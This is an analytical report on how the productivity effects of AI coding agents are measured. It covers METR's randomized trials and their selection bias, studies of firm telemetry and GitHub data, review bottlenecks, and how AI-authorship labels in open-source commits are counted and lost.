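METR began a new trial in August 2025 to find out what the newer tools had changed. It kept the basic design, in which developers chose their own tasks and METR then decided at random where they could use AI. The trial was much larger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part the first time, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February 2026:

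| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to working about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. But both of the newer intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either speedup. METR calls the data an unreliable guide to the tools' effect. Based mainly on what developers said in conversation, it thinks they were probably faster with AI by early 2026. It also thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates.

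The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that would take it away for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Such a task would have shown a time saving of 90%, but it was left out of the random assignment.

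A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50, so the true average saving is 35%. The developer submits all 50 of the first group but holds back half of the second. The trial then sees 75 tasks:

(50 × 10% + 25 × 60%) ÷ 75 ≈ 27%

If the developer held back the whole second group, the trial would show 10%. The coin flips are fair in each case, and 27% is correct for the tasks the developer submitted, but not for the developer's work as a whole. If the developer kept the same habit, a larger trial would only make the 27% more precise.

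METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do a tedious task by hand. METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more, but since pay and tools changed together, the trial can't separate their effects. The lower pay also makes it harder to compare the trials, because some of the original 16 developers may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to AI.

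Developers could also abandon tasks after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandoned tasks that were taking a long time, the remaining tasks would make manual work look faster than it was, and AI would again look less useful. Unlike tasks that developers never submitted, abandoned tasks also undermine the comparison within the trial, because the tasks finished with AI and those finished without it are no longer similar.

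Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, they could reasonably log an hour for each task or 20 minutes for each. METR considered this timing problem less serious than the missing tasks and developers, but it will affect more of the data as more people run agents in parallel.

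### How large could the hidden gain be?

METR published the data, and a blogger writing as TFD used them to look for signs of the missing gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even though the first trial showed how badly they could misjudge its overall effect. This supports METR's view that the tasks developers held back were the ones AI would have sped up most.

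TFD then made a rough guess at the full effect by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that their gains were near the top of the range in the data, where the largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%. This gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately used values that favoured a large gain and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, since the task that would have taken 20 hours by hand is far outside the range of the data. The calculation mostly shows that moderate selection could make a respectable gain look small. The missing work would have to be very different from the work in the trial for the full effect to reach the threefold speedup that the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey.

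### Experiments with newer agents

As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them. Kwa thinks developers' preference for AI had already ruled out a trial of the gains people reported in 2026. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* likewise describes a repeat of the original measurements as unlikely.

METR listed several ways to continue its experiments. It could run shorter, more intensive trials for higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks they hope to do with AI, but even fewer people would agree to take part, and differences in speed between developers would make the result less precise. A third option is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. This prevents people from choosing their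 tasks, but the assigned task may not resemble real work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports on a pilot of that third option. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model, which means it trained an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

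The design addresses much of what went wrong in the second trial. Participants don't have to give up AI, they don't choose the task, and only their active time is counted, which leaves out hours when only the agent is working. But the design also suits agents unusually well, because the script's running time gives them a clear score to improve, which most tickets at the online shop lack.

More importantly, the 1.8 figure compares two models, not AI with manual work. It shows that the choice of model can matter a lot, which is another reason to distrust an average over several years of tools. To measure how much faster developers are with Fable 5 than without AI, METR would need a third group that does the same task by hand. Such a group may be easier to recruit than the people it lost from the second trial, since giving up AI for eight paid hours is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it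 up for half of one's normal work.

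## Records of work inside firms

Many developers now refuse to join a trial that takes AI away from them, but their ordinary work still leaves records. When a developer fixes a bug, the ticketing system stores when the ticket opened and closed, the repository stores the commits and review comments, and the AI tool's log records whether the developer used it that day. This telemetry covers months of real work and doesn't depend on developers remembering how long tasks took. But firms and developers chose for themselves when to adopt AI, so researchers have to find a fair comparison afterwards.

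### Comparing early and late adopters

Suppose a firm adopts an agent, and its developers go from 10 pull requests a week each to 13. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. At a similar firm that adopts the agent a year later, the figure goes from 10 to 11 over the same months. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first:

effect = (13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2

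The estimate is two extra pull requests a week, or 20%, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 30%. The method also removes lasting differences between the firms, so the estimate would still be two if the adopters had gone from 20 to 23.

The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. If the first firm was preparing a big launch and would have reached 12 anyway, the agent added only one pull request and the estimate is twice the true effect. Researchers can check that the groups moved together before adoption, but that check would miss a launch that began in the same month as the agent. The result also depends on whether changes are measured in pull requests or percentages. A rise from 20 to 23 is 15% and a rise from 10 to 11 is 10%, so in percentages the effect shrinks to five percentage points, or one pull request.

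A study of public repositories shows how a comparison group can keep a wider trend from being mistaken for an effect of AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in much the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend.

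Estimates based on records inside firms can differ several-fold depending on the method. Jellyfish sells software that companies use to analyse their engineers' work, and its *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that full adoption of AI coding tools was associated with 113% more pull requests. Two Harvard economists applied difference-in-differences to Jellyfish's records and found a 23% rise after firms adopted agents. Part of the gap arises because full adoption is a bigger step than a firm's first use of an agent. Growing firms may also be keener on AI, in which case a simple correlation would include extra pull requests that came from their growth rather than from the tools.

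### More code at 718 firms, but little more finished work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover about 700,000 workers and combine staff lists, code repositories, issue trackers, calendars and logs from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted a tool early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the comparison is fair because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This argument is convincing when a legal backlog delayed adoption, but less so when managers rushed the purchase through because they had an ambitious year ahead.

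Their August 2026 version gives these effects:

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | No significant rise | No significant rise |

In these records, an issue, or ticket, counts as finished once its code is running in the live system, so the last row is much closer to what customers receive than the first three. A real gain can fail to reach statistical significance if the data are noisy, so Chen and Stratton also report how large a gain could have gone undetected. For agents, they rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Lines of code rose by 30%, so pass-through from code to finished work was at most about 40%.

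Code review offset much of the rest of the gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

Larger pull requests can't explain much of this. Lines rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6% (1.30 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.06). In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change the quality of the drafts that reach reviewers, and worse drafts would account for the extra revisions. New rules may also have contributed. One engineer they interviewed said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company required a senior developer to approve any AI-generated code. Such a rule could make reviews take longer even if the drafts were as good as before.

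Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff and more than 13.8% in their engineering staff. The second limit is loose, because a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 and still be within it.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a revised version dated 14 November 2026, in which the results changed slightly. The revision covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and finished issues by 13.7%, a borderline significant result. The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%.

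The new estimate for finished issues is higher than the 12% that the earlier version treated as the maximum. The set of firms changed between versions, so the increase may not be due to better tools or habits in 2026. Still, agents now seem likely to have raised finished work somewhat. In the new figures, the gain in finished issues is a little under a third of the gain in lines of code.

### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

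Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who reported the 180% rise in commits and 30% rise in releases, followed individual developers rather than firms. They combined the public histories of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot. They did not have rival companies' usage records, so they looked for traces of those companies' tools, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads or the branch names that OpenAI's Codex creates.

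They measured each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed:

| Stage | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The last column gives only the agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. The headline figures are sums across the rows. For commits, 36 + 109 + 34 gives about 180%, and for projects the sum is roughly 50%. No single group of developers was observed through the whole 180% rise, because the completion figures come from people who adopted completion in 2022 and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

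The 30% figure for releases is the sum of only two columns because autonomous agents can't publish releases. If they are also left out of the commit figures, commits rise by 145%, so pass-through from commits to releases is about a fifth, not the sixth implied by the headline figures. Measured from lines of code, pass-through is only 3%. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so this low figure partly reflects the extra length and doesn't necessarily mean that useful work went unreleased.

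The estimates behind the average for releases also differ widely between products. Developers who took up Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and Codex were close to zero. The tools may differ that much, or Claude Code may have attracted people who were better placed to use any agent.

To check whether developers had adopted the tools at the start of a busy period, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a burst of activity that faded completely. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, their commits settled about 23% higher. Some of that increase may well come from Docker making people more productive, so the bias may be smaller than 23%. Even a 23% bias is far too small to explain the 109% rise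 in commits.

Released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The marketplaces also leave out software that firms write for themselves, such as the online shop's payment page.

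### Why one study finds 20% and the other 180%

Both studies find that gains shrink as work moves toward finished software, but one study's figure for commits is nine times the other's. Much of the difference comes from who counts as an adopter. Chen and Stratton treat the whole firm as the adopter, including developers who never open the tool, while Demirer and colleagues count only people who used the tool themselves. If half of a firm's developers use an agent and each makes 40% more commits, the firm's average rises by 20%.

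They also average each developer's percentage change, which gives people who do little as much weight as people who do a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. In their data, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Most professional developers at a software firm are probably more like the most active quarter.

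The work also differs, because someone with a hobby project on GitHub can write, approve and release a change in one evening, whereas a change at a firm often has to wait for a colleague to approve it. Demirer and colleagues could identify only 24% of Copilot's autonomous-agent users from public activity, although those people did most of their agent work in public. Chen and Stratton therefore provide better evidence of how agents will affect a company's output. Even the firms they studied may be unusual, since Woodruff reasonably suspects that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined than most.

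### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose coding takes 30% of the work on a feature, and the other 70% goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. Dubach, a blogger, cites an estimate from the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the whole process, so 30% is realistic. If coding becomes twice as fast:

new time = 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.85

speed-up = 1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18

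If coding takes 30% of the time in a software process and becomes twice as fast, the whole process gets about 18% faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 43% (1 ÷ 0.70). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Imas makes the same point in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* with a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings.

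The 18% assumes that the other stages stay as they were. If review was 20 of the remaining 70 points and now takes 49% longer, the new time is:

0.50 + 0.20 × 1.49 + 0.15 ≈ 0.95

The gain falls from 18% to about 5%.

It may seem odd that review time could rise by half when the number of pull requests rose by only a quarter. Queues behave this way. In the simplest textbook model, where changes arrive at random and one reviewer handles them, the average time from submission to approval is:

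time = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day)

If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 6, each change comes back after 0.25 of a day on average. With 23% more changes, about 7.4 a day, the average rises to 0.38 of a day, about 50% longer, though no single review takes more effort. Queues can't be the whole explanation at Chen and Stratton's firms, because in the November version, active review also took 58.5% longer once a reviewer had started.

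Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with a more flexible formula. If an earlier stage produces A times as much as before, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is zero, extra code adds nothing without extra review, and the larger σ is, the more code can make up for missing reviewers. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. After the first doubling, a firm would therefore gain little from faster coding unless it could also review more.

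The formula holds human effort in the later stages fixed, so it suits a firm that has just adopted agents better than one that has had time to move people into review.

### Smaller studies and a misattributed figure

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor's agent in 2025. LeadDev reports that organisations that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than similar ones that didn't, and that the rates at which developers later fixed or reverted changes did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that agents merely produce more bad code. But the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations with only eight others. If one of the eight had merged 40% fewer pull requests for an unrelated reason, the comparison group's average would have dropped by five points. The study also measured merged code, so it can't show whether customers got 39% more features.

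METR collected another kind of record, transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these as something like an upper limit on the real gain in productivity. The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give an agent, including some that nobody would have done by hand. The model's estimates also take the place of a comparison group, so the result depends on how accurate they are. One advantage of transcripts over surveys is that they record the tasks themselves, so a researcher can assess them again by another method.

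Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, reported in June 2025 that developers with AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests. It drew these figures from the records of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. They are widely attributed to DORA by mistake, though Dubach credits them correctly. DORA's own 2025 figures come from its survey, which could not have counted merged pull requests.

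The Faros figures suggest that counting pull requests can mislead. If pull requests rose by 98% and tasks by 21%, pull requests per task rose by 64% (1.98 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.64). Either developers split the same work into more pieces, or many of the extra pull requests belonged to no recorded task. Faros also compares teams that use AI heavily with teams that use it less, so even the 21% may partly reflect the kind of team that uses AI heavily.

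Records from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests and builds, fit the idea of a bottleneck. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI's data on 28 million automated runs show far more activity on developers' separate branches but flat or falling throughput on the main code.

### What a count of tickets can miss

The online shop could close an issue by accepting a space in a postcode, or by handling every country's postcodes and adding thorough tests. Either way, the count of finished issues rises by one. If agents led developers to take on bigger or better work, output could have grown without any rise in the count.

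Chen and Stratton tested part of this objection. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no sign that the average predicted time rose after firms adopted AI. The number of whole projects, which should be less sensitive to how a team divides work into issues, didn't rise significantly either. Issues therefore probably did not become much bigger.

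Quality is harder to rule out, because two developers can spend the same time on a ticket and produce very different software. Nicholas Arcolano, who leads research at Jellyfish, suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra tests, more careful reviews or cleaning up old code. A firm might benefit from such work for years before the benefit appeared in its ticket count. Arcolano also thinks many companies use AI for low-risk maintenance instead of the features customers notice most.

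If most of the gain were going into better quality, customers should be reporting fewer bugs. According to Woodruff, the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though the estimate was slightly negative. This is weak evidence either way, because a bug can take months to surface and a report doesn't show how much harm the bug did. The count also omits small fixes that nobody writes a ticket for, and agents make those fixes easy. The true rise in useful work could therefore be somewhat larger than 13.7%, but the records give little reason to think it matched the 44% rise in code.

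### Whether review can catch up

Firms have started to adapt. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that after firms adopted agents, labour on coding fell by 22.7% and labour on review rose by 43.4%. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much at first, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. A new colleague at the online shop could approve the postcode fix on the first day, but wouldn't know that the label printer reads the same field.

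Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had also adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% worked at organisations where coding agents reviewed their own code, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the finding about review capacity.

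In a success story about its own developers, Jellyfish reports that they more than doubled their pull requests after turning on an AI reviewer called Bugbot, and that reviewers asked for 39% fewer revisions. But Bugbot users' pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't use it, so the doubling doesn't prove that the team produced more. Each change also took longer to get through the process than before, which Jellyfish attributes to more changes competing for human reviewers' attention.

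A simulation at the end of Chen and Stratton's revised paper, which Woodruff also describes, shows how much software output depends on review. If review stays at its current speed, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Neither number is a forecast to plan around, because the model's assumptions would have to hold for five years, but the gap between them gives managers a strong reason to push for shorter review times. Woodruff worries that a firm can shorten them with smaller changes and better tests, or simply by letting a model approve another model's work, and that the dashboard will show a shorter time to approval in both cases.

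## AI labels in open-source code

Anyone can download a public repository, while few outsiders can inspect a firm's internal records. Every commit has a date, so researchers can count activity in any past month. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI agents.

These histories seldom record who or what wrote the code. The author name on a commit is the one set on the developer's computer. If someone at the online shop has an agent write the postcode fix and then commits it, the history can look the same as if that person had typed every line. Researchers therefore depend on labels, the explicit traces that some tools leave.

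### Five kinds of trace

| Trace | Example | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account as author | GitHub's Copilot agent commits under its own account | The developer commits the agent's work under their own name |
| Commit trailer | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | The user turns the setting off, or merging combines the commits |
| Branch name | A name that starts with "copilot/" | The user changes the prefix |
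| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md | The team keeps the file out of the repository |
| Note or label on a pull request | The label "codex" | Someone edits the text, or there is no pull request |

*Agentic Much?* uses 196 search rules to find such traces of 63 agents. The rules rarely produce false matches. Two researchers checked each item in samples of about 400 and found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files. They had already dropped the rules most likely to produce false matches, such as the one for CONVENTIONS.md, a filename that the agent Aider recommends but many projects use for guidance meant for people.

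Missed cases are a much bigger problem. Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching for its account alone found only 28,154, or 3.3%. Codex was nearly absent from commits but was the largest agent by pull requests. Agents also appear to do mostly feature work when identified through pull requests, but mostly maintenance when identified through commits.

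A configuration file shows only that someone set up an agent. Of 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages, 353 had such a file, but 125 of those had no labelled commit in the past year, according to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026).

### How labels disappear

Users can turn the labels off. *Claude Code Git* (Dubey, 2026) describes an agency that maintains more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes and uses Claude Code every day. After AI trailers appeared in one of its public repositories, the agency added two layers of checks to keep them out. Someone counting trailers there would conclude that the agency hardly used AI.

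Vendors can also make labels unpopular. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits*, reports a dispute over a trailer that links a commit to the chat session behind it. Claude Code adds this trailer by default when running in the cloud or under remote control. Users can turn off the link and keep the co-author line, but some who dislike the link may well turn off both.

Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can remove the trailers on the original commits. Researchers can look up the pull request and label the combined commit instead, as *Agentic Much?* does. This recovers some agent work, but it also labels commits written largely by people.

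Code gets no AI label when a developer pastes it from a chat window or rewrites a function that a model wrote before committing it. If the developer commits the function with a label and rewrites it a month later, the original commit keeps its label even though none of the model's code is left in the program.

### Where the 4% figure comes from

In February 2026, METR mentioned in passing that Claude Code had authored about 4% of GitHub commits. The figure probably comes from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published on 5 February. That article specified public commits, which METR did not, and forecast that the share would exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. Its chart is credited to GitHub and the firm's own team, which is too little information for anyone to repeat the count.

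The figure is still plausible. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports 180,000 Claude Code commits among 27.7 million public commits in one week of September 2025, or about 0.7%. By mid-March 2026, the weekly count was 2.6 million out of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%.

The labelled share of all GitHub commits is harder to estimate. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) reports that GitHub's chief operating officer put the total at 275 million commits a week in April. The 2.6 million labelled commits would be under 1% of that. But the same executive gave a total of 1 billion commits for 2025, an average of 19 million a week, which is fewer than the public commits alone in that September week. The two sources probably count commits differently, so it would be unwise to divide one figure by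 the other.

Later counts of Claude Code's commits are higher but rough. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimates 4.1 million commits in the last week of July 2026 and 9.4 million in all of July, though a full month at that week's rate would total about 18 million. LangPop relies on GitHub's search, which returned totals of 9.5 million and 11 million for the same query seconds apart.

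Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of AI-labelled work on GitHub, counts 3.8 million labelled commits in one week of late November. If the total number of public commits had stayed at its March level, these would make up 6.6% of it. The total has probably grown, so the labelled share could be lower. Either way, the 20% forecast looks far too high for labelled commits.

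The measured share of commits with AI labels can depend more on which projects are sampled than on the search rules. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found labels on less than 1% of about 24,000 commits to 15 important projects, mostly written in C, in the first half of 2026. *A year of ai disclosure in critical packages* applied wider search rules to 5,682 repositories over the same months and found 4.1%. It also tried both sets of rules on both samples. Changing the rules moved the result by about half a percentage point, while changing the sample moved it by three.

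| Source | Period | What carried an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Much?* | January 2025 to February 2026 | 22–29% of 128,018 active projects, partly estimated |
| AI Focus | One week in March 2026 | About 5% of public commits |
| RedMonk | January to June 2026 | Under 1% of commits in 15 projects |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | July 2026 | 5.3% of commits in its repositories |
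| Amplifying | Late November 2026 | 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests |

These figures can all be right. One labelled commit is enough to count a project as an adopter, so the share of projects will be higher than the share of commits. Labels are also concentrated in a few projects. In the 5,682 repositories, ten projects accounted for 41% of labelled commits over the year, and most active projects had none.

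### What the counts are a minimum for

Because so many labels go missing, the number of labelled commits is usually a minimum for the number in which AI took part. False matches can make the count too high, as with one trailer in the critical packages, "Assisted-By: Daniel Stenberg", which names a person rather than an AI tool.

The count includes commits in which AI wrote only part of the code, so it isn't a minimum for code that AI wrote entirely. A developer might write 200 lines by hand, then ask an agent to correct one of them and commit the result. That commit gets the same trailer as one the agent wrote entirely. If every labelled commit were like this, AI would have taken part in 5% of public commits but written almost none of the code. This is very unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the labels alone.

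Nor is the share of commits a minimum for the share of work. Replit's agent, for example, saves a commit after every prompt. If an agent does a tenth of the work on a project but makes three times as many commits for the same amount of work as people do, its share of commits is:

(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

Label counts also favour tools that label their work by default. Codex mostly doesn't sign its commits, and LangPop found about 14,000 with its trailer in July, compared with 9.4 million with Claude's, a ratio of roughly 670 to one. LangPop concludes that one tool "has run away with it". Amplifying, which also counts pull requests, found 1.9 million a week for Claude Code and 286,000 for Codex in late November, or about seven to one. Neither ratio measures how many people use the two products.

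A vendor can make AI use appear to rise by changing how its tool labels commits. According to Amplifying, Cursor's label appeared on almost no commits before February 2026 and on about a million a month that spring, though developers had been using Cursor for years.

Labels can stop working just as suddenly. In Amplifying's November edition, Copilot's agent opened 12,025 pull requests in a week and Google's agent Jules opened 23,134. Four weeks later, the index showed 170 for Copilot and nine for Jules. A broken signal is the better explanation, because two competing products are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month. Amplifying nevertheless treats Copilot's decline as real because it counts that agent's account exactly. The December edition still calls Jules "the quiet riser", which suggests that nobody had checked the text against the new numbers.

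### Which agents' pull requests get merged

Labels also let researchers follow what happens to an agent's work after it is submitted. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests from five agents. A later version has 932,791, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Most of the detailed studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. This is the same subset that had so few recorded human reviews.

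*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average acceptance rates of 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code and 45% for Copilot. Copilot's agent opens its own pull requests, so its failures are public. With another tool, the developer may check the result first and open a pull request only if it is good. The rates are therefore not a ranking of the tools' quality.

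Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and do 50 of them well. The first agent opens 100 pull requests and maintainers merge 50, so its acceptance rate is 50%. The second agent's user discards 40 of the failures and opens pull requests for the other 60 tasks. Maintainers merge the 50 good ones, so the second agent's acceptance rate is 83%.

Codex also accounts for 65% of the subset and Claude Code for only 1.4%, so an overall rate mostly describes Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excluded Codex, because a "codex" label doesn't show what the agent contributed, and found that 46% of the other four agents' bug fixes were rejected.

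A comparison with human work needs similar people and projects on both sides. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same developers and projects. Claude Code's were merged less often, but the developers may have given it different tasks from the ones they did themselves. A rejection also doesn't always mean the code was bad. Another study the paper cites attributed most rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

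Amplifying's recent merge rates are higher, at 91% for Claude Code and 68% for Copilot. Better models could explain part of the rise, but Amplifying also counts work that people merge themselves in projects where nobody else reviews it.

A label that identifies only bot accounts can also be too narrow to measure AI use, because it misses AI-written code that people submit from their own accounts. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* examined 33,228 merged pull requests from vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. vLLM went from 38 merged pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. Bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the total, and the paper concludes that the growth was "overwhelmingly human-driven".

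That conclusion doesn't follow, because the projects' metadata doesn't show AI authorship, as the paper notes. The study covers these two projects partly because their teams use AI tools heavily. If a developer has Claude Code write a change and then submits it, the analysis counts the change as human. The result shows only that people's accounts submitted the work, not who or what wrote it. The study also doesn't give an acceptance rate. Its "merge rate" divides the pull requests merged in a month by those opened that month, so it can exceed 100% when a team clears a backlog.

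### Disclosure rules and bans

Projects can ask contributors to label their own AI work. Few ban such work outright. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of 86 organisations, found that bans are concentrated among projects that write low-level system software, where reviewers have the least time to spare.

Two of the best-known bans come from such projects. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools. In June 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. It did so because contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the copyright status of a model's output was unclear.

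By contrast, *[PATCH] docs* spelled out in spring 2026 that anyone who had used an advanced coding tool for work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, must add an "Assisted-by" trailer, and that leaving it out could delay acceptance. The trailer named the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information.

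In October the maintainers agreed to drop the AI tag requirement, Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, also opposes a ban on AI coding, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By November the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution. The person who submits the code must still review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it, and only a person may sign it off.

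Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. That may be enough for reviewers, but a cover letter isn't part of a commit, so a later search of the code's history could miss this information. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether a serious defect came from a model.

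A change in the rules can therefore look like a change in use:

labelled share = share of commits with AI help × share of those that get a label

Here is how three rules might work out in an invented project:

| Rule | Commits with AI help | Share of those labelled | Labelled share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Duty to disclose | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Ban | 15% | 0% | 0% |

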